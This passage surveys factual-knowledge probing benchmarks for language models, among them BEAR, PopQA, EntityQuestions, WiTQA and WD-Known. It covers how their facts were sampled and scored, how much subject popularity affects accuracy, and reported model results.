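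For a third group of relations, Wikidata's lists of correct answers are often incomplete. For example, "made from material" may give only an object's main components, so a model that correctly names another component would be marked wrong.

The last reason is that a relation can be too broad. "Country" links events, ships, roles, websites and codes of standards to countries, so it is hard to write one sentence that suits all of them.

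These relations vary in difficulty. In KAMEL, OPT-13b scored 55.1% on "country", 22.3% on "made from material" and 8.2% on "residence". The case for dropping them is that their scores are hard to interpret, whether high or low.

BEAR also leaves out numerical answers, so it has no questions about founding years, such as that of the USTC Hackergame. It accepts only one answer per question but keeps relations such as "educated at" and "instrument", although a person can attend two universities or play two instruments. For these relations, whether a question has a single answer depends on which facts Wiland and colleagues selected.

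### Filtering and balancing the facts

The facts come from a full January 2022 download of Wikidata. Wiland and colleagues removed items without an English label, then compared spellings to filter out names that give away the answer, such as "Apple Watch". This method does not catch a surname like Nilsson.

Wiland and colleagues also looked for answers of the wrong type. "Head of government" usually links a country to a person, such as Joe Biden, but for some countries the answer was a job title, such as "president". They had GPT-4 flag such outliers, then decided case by case whether to remove them.

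They then sampled the facts so that every answer within a relation is correct equally often, and favored items with Wikipedia pages in several languages. This left 40,916 facts for 78 relations. Testing BERT-base on this set took almost four and a half hours on one graphics card, so they also made a smaller version, usually called BEAR, that takes about 16 minutes.

For the smaller set, Wiland and colleagues allowed at most 25 possible answers for each many-to-one relation. They also excluded any subject or object whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, which is roughly three or four a day. From the remaining subjects of many-to-one relations, they took the most viewed. Eighteen relations did not meet these conditions, which left 46 many-to-one relations with about 150 facts each. The other 14 relations are one-to-one, and for these they drew 60 facts at random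 rather than by popularity.

| | LAMA | KAMEL | BEAR, large set | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 41 | 234 | 78 | 60 |
| Facts or questions | 34,039 | 46,800 | 40,916 | 7,731 |
| Answers longer than one token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical answers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Accepted answers per question | 1 | Up to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal answer frequencies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preference for well-known items | No | No | Yes | Yes, stronger |
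| Task | Fill in one token | Write the answer | Rank listed answers | Rank listed answers |

A many-to-one relation in BEAR has about 23 possible answers on average, each correct for six or seven subjects. A model that gave the same one of these answers for every subject would score about 4%.

BEAR's version of the "continent" relation has six possible answers, each correct equally often. This makes scores much easier to interpret, because a model can't raise its score by favouring one continent. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025) tested three models on it in *LM-PUB-QUIZ*. Mistral-7B scored 98%, GPT-2 62% and RoBERTa-base 45%, compared with 17% for random guessing. RoBERTa-base leaned towards South America and Antarctica, and the other two towards Europe.

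### Ranking whole sentences

BEAR puts each possible answer into the template and ranks the resulting sentences by log-likelihood.

What matters is how probable an answer *a* is, given the rest of the sentence *t*:

log p(*a* | *t*) = log p(*a*, *t*) − log p(*t*)

The last term is the same for every candidate because only the answer changes, so the program can leave it out and rank the candidates by the log-likelihood of the whole sentence.

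In the Uganda example, raising *e* to each log-likelihood and dividing by the total turns the four values into shares that add up to 100%:

| Sentence ending | Log-likelihood | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 65% |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 26% |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 7% |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 2% |

More than a third of the total goes to capitals in Asia and South America, but the shares depend on which capitals are listed, and these four are only an illustration. A one-to-one relation in BEAR has 60 candidates, and a city close to Uganda might be a stronger candidate than Thimphu.

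Ranking sentences lets researchers compare causal models with masked models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. A causal model predicts each token from those before it, which gives the sentence's log-likelihood directly. Masked models don't provide this, so Wiland and colleagues compute a pseudo log-likelihood. They hide one token at a time, record the probability the model gives it based on the rest of the sentence, and add up the logarithms. When they hide part of a word, they also hide the later parts, which would otherwise reveal it.

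The totals for the two kinds of model are on different scales, but the program never compares totals across models. It ranks the sentences scored by each model, then compares how often each model ranks the correct one first. An answer can have any number of tokens and appear anywhere in the sentence, so researchers no longer have to discard facts because of differences between tokenisers, as they did with LAMA.

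Adding up the tokens' log probabilities works better than averaging them. A word like "souvenir" may consist of the tokens "so", "uven" and "ir". Once the model has seen the first two, the third is almost certain, so its log probability is close to zero. Averaging lets such easy tokens raise the score of a long answer. When Wiland and colleagues tried averaging, the models generally did worse.

### Results for 22 models and later ones

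Wiland and colleagues tested 16 causal and 6 masked models with three templates per relation. A BEAR score is the percentage of facts answered correctly, averaged over the templates. The table lists half of the models, with each model's number of weights in billions.

| Model | Type | Weights (billions) | BEAR | Large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Causal | 13 | 66.9% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Causal | 7 | 65.4% | 41.0% |
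| Gemma 7B | Causal | 7 | 63.7% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Causal | 2 | 51.5% | 29.1% |
| OPT-30b | Causal | 30 | 47.9% | 25.6% |
| OPT-13b | Causal | 13 | 45.4% | 24.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal | 1.6 | 26.2% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 0.36 | 21.5% | 11.1% |
| BERT-large | Masked | 0.34 | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| BERT-base | Masked | 0.11 | 18.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 0.14 | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| Random guessing | | | 4.7% | 2.5% |

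Larger models did better within every family, although the two BERT models were only 1.5 points apart. A model's generation mattered more than its size, since Gemma 2B outscored OPT-30b, a 2022 model 15 times larger. BERT-base scored about 5 points more than GPT-2, although GPT-2 has slightly more weights. This comparison would have been impossible with LAMA's method. Wiland and colleagues suggest that using the text on both sides of a word may help a model learn facts.

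Wording still affects the scores. BERT-base answered 63% of the "capital of" questions correctly with the template "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Far too few governments sit outside the capital to explain the difference. The Llama 2 models did not show this drop.

To check that the test measures what a model has read, Wiland and colleagues also tried BioGPT, which has GPT-2's design but was trained only on titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. It scored 10.8%, against 19.0% for GPT-2 medium. Most of the facts in BEAR are unrelated to biomedicine, so BioGPT's 6-point lead over random guessing suggests that some of the questions can be partly guessed.

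Ploner and colleagues later turned the test into a software library, LM-PUB-QUIZ, with a public leaderboard. They labelled the relations by subject area and found that versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa did best on geography and worst on the arts and films.

Newer models of similar size have not scored higher than Llama 2 on BEAR. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 29 models on BEAR with five templates per relation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2%, Gemma 3 12B 53.9% and Qwen3.5 9B 51.0%. Gemma 3 4B scored 40.5%, while the older and smaller Gemma 2B scored 50.0%. The extra templates explain little of this, since they lowered Gemma 2B's score by only 1.5 points.

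The newer models may really hold fewer of these facts, or ranking sentences may miss some of what they have gained. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. They gave 95 models questions from ten multiple-choice tests, and also had the models rank the same answers written out as statements. Accuracy rose sharply with model size on the questions, but only slowly on the ranking. However, their ranking used averages, which Wiland and colleagues had found to work worse than sums, and BEAR scores do rise strongly with size in some model families. OPT, for example, went from 16.4% with 125 million weights to 47.9% with 30 billion. Asking the newer models about BEAR's facts in ordinary questions would be a more direct test.

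All of these results are for models whose weights anyone can download. The method needs the probability of every token in a given sentence, which the companies behind the leading commercial models generally do not provide.

### Choosing from a list

Ranking a fixed list of answers is easier than producing one, because the list already contains the right answer. Ploner and colleagues tested BERT-base both ways on LAMA's facts. The model scored 31.3% when it filled in the missing word from its whole vocabulary and 40.5% when it ranked the possible answers for the relation.

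The length of the list matters even more. GPT-2 large scored 20.1% on BEAR's one-to-one relations when Wiland and colleagues gave it all 60 candidates, and 49.0% when Kissling and colleagues cut the list to five. The expected score from random guessing also rises, from 1.7% with 60 candidates to 20% with five, which explains much of the gain but not all. A BEAR score is therefore meaningful only for a particular list of candidates, and a score of 60% does not mean that the model could state 60% of the facts unaided.

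A list of possible answers has the advantage of separating knowledge of a fact from knowledge of the expected format. Ploner and colleagues continued training BERT-base on physics abstracts and tested it during the training. By the end, its score for filling in words had fallen by about 95%, but its ranking score on the same facts had fallen by only about 60%. Its top suggestions for Marie Curie's native language had become "considered", "discussed" and "presented". These words suit a scientific abstract, but they don't show whether the model still links Curie to Polish. Part of the difference between the two declines is due to random guessing, which scores higher on a short list.

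BEAR's answers are less ambiguous than LAMA's and about as accurate. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 facts from BEAR's large set by hand and confirmed 96. In 11% of the BEAR questions, another candidate was also correct, compared with 35% for LAMA, where any word in BERT's vocabulary was a candidate. The researchers expect fewer such cases in BEAR's smaller set.

Some labels are also still ambiguous. One question asks which country Ronaldo represents, and the Wikidata item is for the Brazilian player Ronaldo Luís Nazário de Lima. Llama 2 13B chose Portugal, presumably because of Cristiano Ronaldo, and gave it 95% of the total.

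Balancing stops a model from scoring well by repeating one answer, but not from making a good guess about each subject. Llama 2 13B answered that Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist, died in Turkey. He died in Sweden, but the same kind of guess would be right for many other people. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) control for such guesses by training two models, one of them without the sentences that contain the fact. They count the fact as learned from those sentences only if the model trained with them ranks the right answer first and the other model does not. This is a much stronger test, but it requires training a model for the purpose.

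### Well-known subjects and rarely stated facts

The preference for well-known items removes most of the islands and hamlets that fill a random sample, and it also raises the scores. Llama 2 13B scored 67% on BEAR and 42% on the large set, which has less popular items. The large set also has longer lists of answers and 18 more relations, so popularity accounts for only part of the 25-point difference.

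Facts about a well-known subject can be obscure. BEAR tests whether a model knows that the actor Rosamund Pike plays the cello. Millions of people know who Pike is, but few texts mention that she plays it.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences in it that name both the subject and the object of each BEAR fact. The models scored between 79% and 89% on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and between 26% and 33% on the rest. Their overall scores were within about 2 points of their scores on the rarer facts, which implies that only about 3% of BEAR's facts reach 1,024 sentences. The counts are rough, because they miss sentences that use a pronoun such as "she" instead of a name and include sentences that mention both names without stating the fact.

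To describe how accuracy grows with repetition, Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all eight models. With *x* as the number of sentences, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

F(*x*) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

where α is higher for models that learn more from each repetition. It ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the larger Llama model. At *x* = 0 the formula gives 12% for every model, well above the 4.7% for random guessing. The difference could come from educated guesses or from sentences that the count missed.

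On the most rarely stated facts, larger models clearly outperformed smaller ones of the same design. On facts found in more than 1,024 sentences, larger models had no consistent advantage, and the smaller Llama model scored 88.7% to the larger one's 85.4%. BEAR can still separate models by how well they retain rarely stated facts if those facts concern things many people look up, but it is of little use for obscure subjects.

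## PopQA and sampling by page views

PopQA includes the obscure subjects that BEAR leaves out, and records how many people read about each one. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues wanted to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Earlier studies had often counted how frequently the answer appeared in training text. A program can't do that before it has the answer, but it can look up how popular the subject is.

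### Drawing 14,000 facts from 16 relations

PopQA has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations. Six relations mainly describe people (occupation, place of birth, father, mother, religion and sport), six describe creative works (genre, author, director, producer, screenwriter and composer), three describe places (country, capital and "capital of"), and one is colour. Each relation has one handwritten template, such as "Who was the director of [X]?" Mallen and colleagues tried other wordings and found that the results changed little.

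Each subject comes with its monthly page views, but these did not decide which facts went in. Instead, Mallen and colleagues counted how often the subject's names appeared in an 800 MB sample of C4, a collection of web text. For each triple they drew a random number *R* between 0 and 1, and kept the triple only if the frequency *f* satisfied

*f* > e^(8*R* − 6)

The chance of keeping a triple is therefore (ln *f* + 6) / 8, up to a maximum of 1. If *f* is a plain count, a triple is never kept if its subject doesn't appear in the sample, has a 75% chance if the subject appears once, and is always kept if the subject appears eight times or more. PopQA's tail is less obscure than Wikidata's because it leaves out subjects whose names are missing from the web sample. Sampling stopped at 2,000 triples for any one relation.

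The rule also counts every use of a name, so the count for a film called *Black* includes uses of the word that have nothing to do with the film. PopQA contains a question about that film, along with questions about a magazine called *Unknown* and the city of Pierre in South Dakota. The sampling rule may have favoured such names, which make poor questions. When asked "In what country is Pierre?", GPT-3 answered France.

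PopQA also records page views for the object, and *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks questions by the average of subject and object views. This average mostly reflects the larger number. If a village has 100 views and its country has a million, a question asking which country the village is in scores 500,050 and looks popular.

### EntityQuestions and hyperlink counts

EntityQuestions is a year older and was built to test retrievers, the programs that search a collection for passages likely to contain an answer. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues introduced it in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). They chose 24 relations, each with more than 2,000 triples in T-REx and a clear question form, and excluded relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender. They randomly sampled up to 1,000 facts per relation. A typical question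 is "Where was Arve Furset born?"

The main EntityQuestions set is a plain random sample from T-REx, although Mallen and colleagues describe it as sampled according to hyperlink counts. Sciavolino and colleagues used hyperlink counts only in a separate analysis of three relations: place of birth, headquarters and creator. For each relation, they sorted Wikidata's triples by the number of Wikipedia links to the subject and divided them into eight groups with roughly equal total link counts. The group with the most famous subjects therefore contains far fewer of them than the group with the least famous.

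In that analysis, a retriever that compares learned representations of text did well on the best-known subjects and much worse on the rest. BM25, an older method that matches words, was less sensitive to popularity. On the main set, BM25's top 20 results included a passage containing the answer for 72.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for the learned retriever.

Random sampling left EntityQuestions with few popular subjects. PopQA weights its sampling by page views, so it has enough popular subjects to compare models across the whole range of popularity. Neither set reflects how often people ask about each subject.

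### What substring marking accepts

PopQA counts a response as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, even inside a longer word. Applied literally, this rule would accept "It is considered blue" when the answer is "red", because "considered" ends in "red".

The scoring rule can also reject a true answer that Wikidata lacks. For the producer of the film *The Faculty*, the expected answer is Robert Rodriguez. GPT-3 was marked correct when it named both Elizabeth Avellan and Rodriguez, but incorrect when it named only Avellan, who did produce the film.

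A match does not prove that the model understood the question. When given a Wikipedia paragraph about a basketball player named Pierre, GPT-3 changed its answer about the city of Pierre, South Dakota, to "Pierre is from the United States", which counted as correct.

Ambiguous names are a more serious problem because they affect obscure subjects most. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) collected rivers, natural disasters and car models from Wikidata and found that the less popular ones were more likely to share a name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. Low scores on rare subjects may therefore be partly due to questions too ambiguous for anyone to answer with confidence. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions for which their retriever had failed to find the right passage. They attributed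 24% of the failures to ambiguous names such as "Finale", the name of both a song and an album.

### The 2022 scores

Mallen and colleagues tested eight open models from the GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 1.3 to 20 billion weights, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25%.

On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the differences almost disappeared:

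| Model | Accuracy on the 4,000 least popular questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 6B | 15% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 19% |

Accuracy rose clearly with model size only for subjects with more than about 10,000 monthly views. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models reliably know facts about less popular subjects than smaller models do, but they did not expect models of practical size to do so for much of the long tail of unpopular subjects.

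The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-3. To save money, Mallen and colleagues gave it questions without examples, whereas they gave the open models 15 completed examples before each question, one from each of the other relations. GPT-3's lead might have been larger with the same prompts.

The PopQA paper also reports the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly, counted as 1 or 0. It was about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B and about 0.4 for davinci-003. The correlation is weaker for the small model because it also gets many questions about popular subjects wrong. Even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in whether answers were correct (0.4² = 0.16). Page views are therefore useful for comparing large groups of questions, but they can't reliably predict whether a model will know a particular answer.

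Giving davinci-003 a Wikipedia paragraph along with each question corrected a wrong answer in 17% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 10%. The paragraph contained the answer in only 14% of the cases where it made a correct answer wrong. Mallen and colleagues therefore set a popularity threshold for each relation and supplied a retrieved paragraph only for subjects below it. The best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

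### Why "country" is easy and "director" is not

The link between popularity and accuracy varies greatly by relation. It was strongest for "director", where all three models that Mallen and colleagues plotted did better on more popular films. For "country", accuracy was high at every level of popularity and showed no trend.

Both kinds of guessing found in LAMA also work on some PopQA questions. A model can often infer a village's country from its name, and it can answer "red" to every question about colour and sometimes be right. But a title rarely points to a film's director or a book's author, and thousands of people have directed films or written books, so a model that has never read about the work has little to go on. For "author", "director" and "occupation", accuracy was fairly low and the larger models' scores followed popularity closely.

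Including easily guessed relations makes a model look better on rare facts and hides part of the effect of popularity. Suppose half the questions in a test ask which country a place is in, and half ask who directed a film. A model gets 75% of the country questions right however obscure the place, but its score on directors rises from 10% for obscure films to 60% for famous ones. Its overall score then rises from 42.5% for obscure subjects to 67.5% for famous ones, a difference of 25 points, compared with 50 points for directors alone.

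Relations like "director" and "author" are therefore better for measuring what a model has stored about obscure subjects. "Country" may still belong in a test of how well a model answers ordinary questions, where a good guess is useful to the person asking. In either case, the score for each relation is more informative than the total. The 15 to 19% on PopQA's least popular questions includes an unknown number of successful guesses, so it probably overestimates stored knowledge, even though ambiguous names lower the score.

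### Counting documents that contain the answer

Page views are counted for a whole subject, but a model learns from text about a particular fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) came much closer to measuring how much of that text a model sees. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents in a model's training text that mention both Dante and Florence. They used questions from two existing sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, rather than writing new ones from Wikidata. Finding the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a computer with 128 processor cores.

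BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Across the whole set, accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mentioned the subject and with the number that mentioned the answer. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither number correlated with accuracy. A much-discussed subject apparently helps mostly because more documents also mention the answer. This is a reason to doubt page views as a measure for rarely stated facts.

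Joint mentions are also only an approximation. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and the remaining 40% only mentioned both names or had been matched by mistake.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are also harder for reasons unrelated to training text. They checked how well people had answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest related training documents, so the questions themselves were not harder.

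They also trained two versions of a model with 4.8 billion weights. For the second version, they chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, which removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, with little difference between them. The experiment supports a causal link between repeated mentions and accuracy, which page views alone could not establish.

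### Minor facts about famous people

WiTQA also uses Wikidata, but measures the popularity of a subject separately from the popularity of a subject paired with a relation. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) matched Wikidata triples to Wikipedia abstracts through the abstracts' hyperlinks. They then counted how often each subject appeared in the resulting triples, and how often it appeared with a particular relation. The pair (Chicago, country), for example, has a high count because many abstracts mention both Chicago and the United States.

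They chose 32 relations and sorted the triples into seven ranges by the count for the pair, from 1–4 to 1,000 or more. They took up to 200 triples per relation from each range, which gave 14,837 questions. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the questions, because a template like "What sport does [X] play?" works for the baseball player Shohei Ohtani but not for the 2008–09 Maltese Premier League. People rewrote the 743 questions that still failed automatic checks after three attempts.

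Three of the examples show what the two counts capture. The percentiles give each one's position within WiTQA, and the answers are from GPT-3.5 without any retrieved text:

| Fact | Subject's percentile | Percentile of subject with relation | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States | 95.0 | 97.4 | Correct |
| George H. W. Bush attended Yale University | 89.5 | 41.8 | Correct |
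| Ellen Litman attended the University of Pittsburgh | 10.3 | 17.9 | Wrong ("Stanford University") |

A measure based only on the subject would put Bush's university close to Chicago's country, although abstracts mention it far less often.

Maekawa and colleagues tested ten models, from Flan-T5-small with 60 million weights to GPT-4. Accuracy rose steadily with both counts, but not with page views. Even Flan-T5-large, with 770 million weights, reached about 80% on facts whose pair appeared more than 1,000 times.

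Maekawa and colleagues then divided the questions at the median of each count, which was 12 for the subject and 5 for the pair. The GPT models scored above 80% when both counts were high and scored poorly when both were low. When only one was high, the largest models answered correctly at least as often as BM25 found a passage containing the answer. They concluded that large models can learn minor facts about famous subjects and the main facts about lesser-known ones.

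The second half of that conclusion is based on a narrow range of counts. A pair can't normally appear more often than its subject, so in questions with a minor subject and a frequent pair, the pair appeared only 6 to 12 times. These facts are still fairly rare, and the medians come from WiTQA's sample, not from Wikidata as a whole.

The counts also miss many facts. Maekawa and colleagues report that 65% of the questions in PopQA and 62% in EntityQuestions never appeared in the triples they extracted. But EntityQuestions drew all its facts from T-REx, which had already matched them to Wikipedia abstracts. Although some abstracts will have changed since, a count of zero must often mean that the method missed the fact. WiTQA is better than PopQA for measuring the effect of repetition on common facts, but it can't reliably distinguish a rarely stated fact from an absent one.

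### Recent scores and the 1,399 rarest questions

Researchers still use PopQA in 2026, mostly to test new training, retrieval or compression methods. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), a study of how to store models in less memory, divides 5,000 PopQA questions into five popularity groups. Among questions that a Qwen model had originally answered correctly, one of the methods tested introduced more errors for less popular subjects, a difference that an average over all questions would not have shown.

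Zhang and colleagues report closed-book scores by how frequent the subject is:

| Model | 10–100 | 100–10,000 | Above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 13.5% | 21.2% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.9% | 21.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% |

Mallen and colleagues tested GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the name GPT-Neo. On PopQA, Llama 3 was well ahead of GPT-J on popular subjects but less than a percentage point ahead on the rarest. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 also did worst on the rarest subjects in EntityQuestions, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 36.8% on frequent subjects to 20.6% on the rarest.

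Many papers use only a subset of 1,399 PopQA questions about rare subjects, a practice that became common after the 2024 paper *Self-RAG*. *Co-LMLM* (2026) defines rare as fewer than 100 page views a month, while *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) defines it as fewer than 100 a week, a limit of more than 400 a month. Both cite the same source and have the same number of questions. PopQA's popularity figures are monthly, so "monthly" is almost certainly right. The subset is about a tenth of PopQA, so its subjects are considerably rarer than those of the 4,000 questions in the 2022 comparison.

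Crespin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on this subset without access to any other source:

| Qwen3 size (billions of weights) | Accuracy on the rare subset |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.4% |
| 1.7 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 23.4% |
| 8 | 27.3% |

These scores are hard to reconcile with those in *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026). *PretrainRL* reports only 13% on PopQA as a whole for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 16% for the 8-billion one. Both teams used the base models, yet the scores above are about 10 points higher on what should be the harder questions.

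The difference in method probably explains this. Crespin and colleagues turned the questions into sentences for the model to complete, which suits a base model, and replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia article titles. These titles often include a clarification in brackets, like "(song)" or "(Argentina)", which identifies the subject and sometimes helps with the answer. *Co-LMLM* accepts a match only within the first 100 characters of the response. PopQA scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompts, names and marking are the same.

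Scores also depend on how many answers a model gives. When Liu and colleagues had each model produce several likely answers instead of one, the right answer was among them for 32% of questions with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 37% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Giving more answers also gives a model more chances to guess correctly, so probably only part of the increase reflects knowledge that a single answer misses.

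### Larger models and the long tail

The 2022 forecast has held up reasonably well for small models. Llama 3 8B is newer and somewhat larger than GPT-J, but it scored barely higher on the rarest subjects. However, GPT-3.5 scored twice as high as GPT-J on those subjects, and Qwen3's score on the rare subset rose by 11 points as the model grew about 13-fold. That is roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in size, which is too large a gain to describe as flat.

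Kandpal and colleagues had earlier reached a different conclusion from Mallen and colleagues, calling the effect of scale on rare knowledge highly beneficial. For questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of its size. But the slope was so shallow that matching a strong system trained for the task would have taken more than 10^18 weights, millions of times as many as BLOOM-176B has. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they tested and assumes that later models would learn no more efficiently than BLOOM.

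Evidence from much larger models suggests that it was too pessimistic to think scale does almost nothing for rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts for which sources give different answers. A model gets full credit only if it recalls all the verified answers. Open models with fewer than 10 billion weights did so for 5.5% of the questions on average, while the best model with more than a trillion did so for 52.4%. The questions are not from PopQA, and the comparison is between an average and a single best model, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

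Popularity still affects what recent models recall. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how many facts three models could recall about 600 Wikidata items, divided into three groups by number of statements. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 26% to 36%, while Llama 4 Scout stayed between 6% and 8% in all three groups. Statement counts are a rough measure of popularity, but the pattern resembles PopQA's, where the stronger models also depended more on popularity.

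None of these results includes a PopQA score for the leading models of late 2026. Such a score would need careful interpretation, because the questions have been public since 2022 and Braslavski and colleagues warn that older test sets may be in training text. New questions drawn from the same 16 relations, with current page views and unambiguous names, would test the forecast more fairly.

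## Random and region-balanced samples in WD-Known and DLAMA

PopQA leaves out subjects whose names never appear in a sample of web text. Veseli and colleagues applied no such filter when they built WD-Known in 2023. They sampled Wikidata at random, so the dataset reflects whatever Wikidata's editors and bots have entered. They wanted to know whether a language model could fill gaps in the database, which already covers famous subjects well. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) takes similar numbers of facts from different parts of the world, regardless of how much Wikidata contains about each.

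### A random sample of LAMA's relations

Veseli and colleagues randomly drew up to 100,000 subjects for each of LAMA's 41 relations and included every object that Wikidata lists for them. The sample contains 3.99 million facts about 2.96 million subjects, many of which have no Wikipedia page or English label. The researchers found that LAMA's subjects have, on average, much longer Wikipedia pages with many more links than the subjects in this sample.

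A database should contain few errors, so the score in WD-Known is recall at 90% precision. A program sorts BERT's answers for a relation from most to least probable and accepts them from the top as long as at least 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If a relation has 1,000 facts and the program can accept 200 answers, 180 of them correct, before precision drops below 90%, recall is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%.

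| Relation | LAMA | WD-Known |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
| Language spoken | 33% | 26% |
| Official language | 37% | 25% |
| Headquarters location | 52% | 4% |
| Developer | 64% | 4% |
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| Capital | 60% | 1% |
| Capital of | 81% | 0.6% |
| Member of | 52% | 0.01% |

The three language relations stayed at 25% or more, but no other relation exceeded 4%, and 14 of the 41 scored zero. Veseli and colleagues conclude that earlier test sets had led researchers to overestimate what BERT could add to a database.

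The obscurity of the subjects explains only part of the fall. About 47% of the answers in WD-Known have more than one token, but BERT could give only one-token answers in this test. Its confident wrong answers to those questions also lower precision, so the program accepts fewer answers. For eight relations, Veseli and colleagues trained BERT further on part of WD-Known, added up to 2,000 answers per relation to its vocabulary, and tested it on subjects absent from this further training. Average recall at 90% precision rose from 12% to 29%. For citizenship it rose from 0% to 23%, probably in part because the original template called for an adjective like "French" where the stored answer is "France". A score of zero in WD-Known therefore doesn't mean BERT had learned nothing useful about the relation.

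### Checking predictions for facts that Wikidata lacks

Veseli and colleagues then tested predictions for values that were actually missing from Wikidata. For seven relations, they sampled subjects that had no value but were of a suitable type, so that a model would not be asked for a person's capital, for example. They kept the predictions whose confidence met the 90% threshold, chose 50 per relation, and paid people to look each one up on the web.

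| Relation | Confirmed by a source | Plausible | Unknown, implausible or false | Subjects with an English Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 52% | 38% | 10% | 8% |
| Native language | 48% | 34% | 18% | 16% |
| Language spoken | 46% | 36% | 18% | 28% |
| Headquarters location | 34% | 48% | 18% | 26% |
| Original language of a film | 56% | 20% | 24% | 32% |
| Developer | 50% | 12% | 38% | 74% |
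| Manufacturer | 20% | 2% | 78% | 10% |

Veseli and colleagues count plausible answers as true, so they score 248 of the 350 predictions as true. The checkers found a source for only 153. For example, the Wikipedia article on Marcus Adams, a Canadian football player, does not give his native language, so a person who accepts "English" is making much the same guess as BERT.

BERT did best on citizenship, although few of the people in those facts had an English Wikipedia page for it to learn from. It was probably predicting the answer from the name, as it often did in LAMA.

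Later models also made too many errors to fill gaps in Wikidata without further filtering. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,000 WD-Known samples per relation and found an average precision of 49% and recall of 48%. They estimated that GPT-3, restricted to confident answers, could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at 90% accuracy for about $168,000. About 18 million of these facts would give the language a work is written in, which a model can often infer from the title.

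Their human check also showed that accuracy on recorded facts is a poor guide to accuracy on missing ones. They had set the confidence thresholds so that between 75% and 95% of GPT-3's answers about recorded facts were right. For the missing facts they checked, only 14% of its answers about capitals, 24% about owners and 30% about countries of origin were right. A place with no capital entered in Wikidata is probably an unusual case. Even a random sample of Wikidata represents only the facts that editors have entered.

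### Why a missing fact is not a false one

Marie Curie held Polish, Russian and French citizenship. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, imagine a database that lists only the Polish one. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the database is false, so Curie was not French. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact may be true or false. A company can reasonably apply the closed-world assumption to its list of employees, but most large databases built from the web follow the open-world assumption because nobody expects them to be complete. According to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), Wikidata then named the father of only 2% of the people in it.

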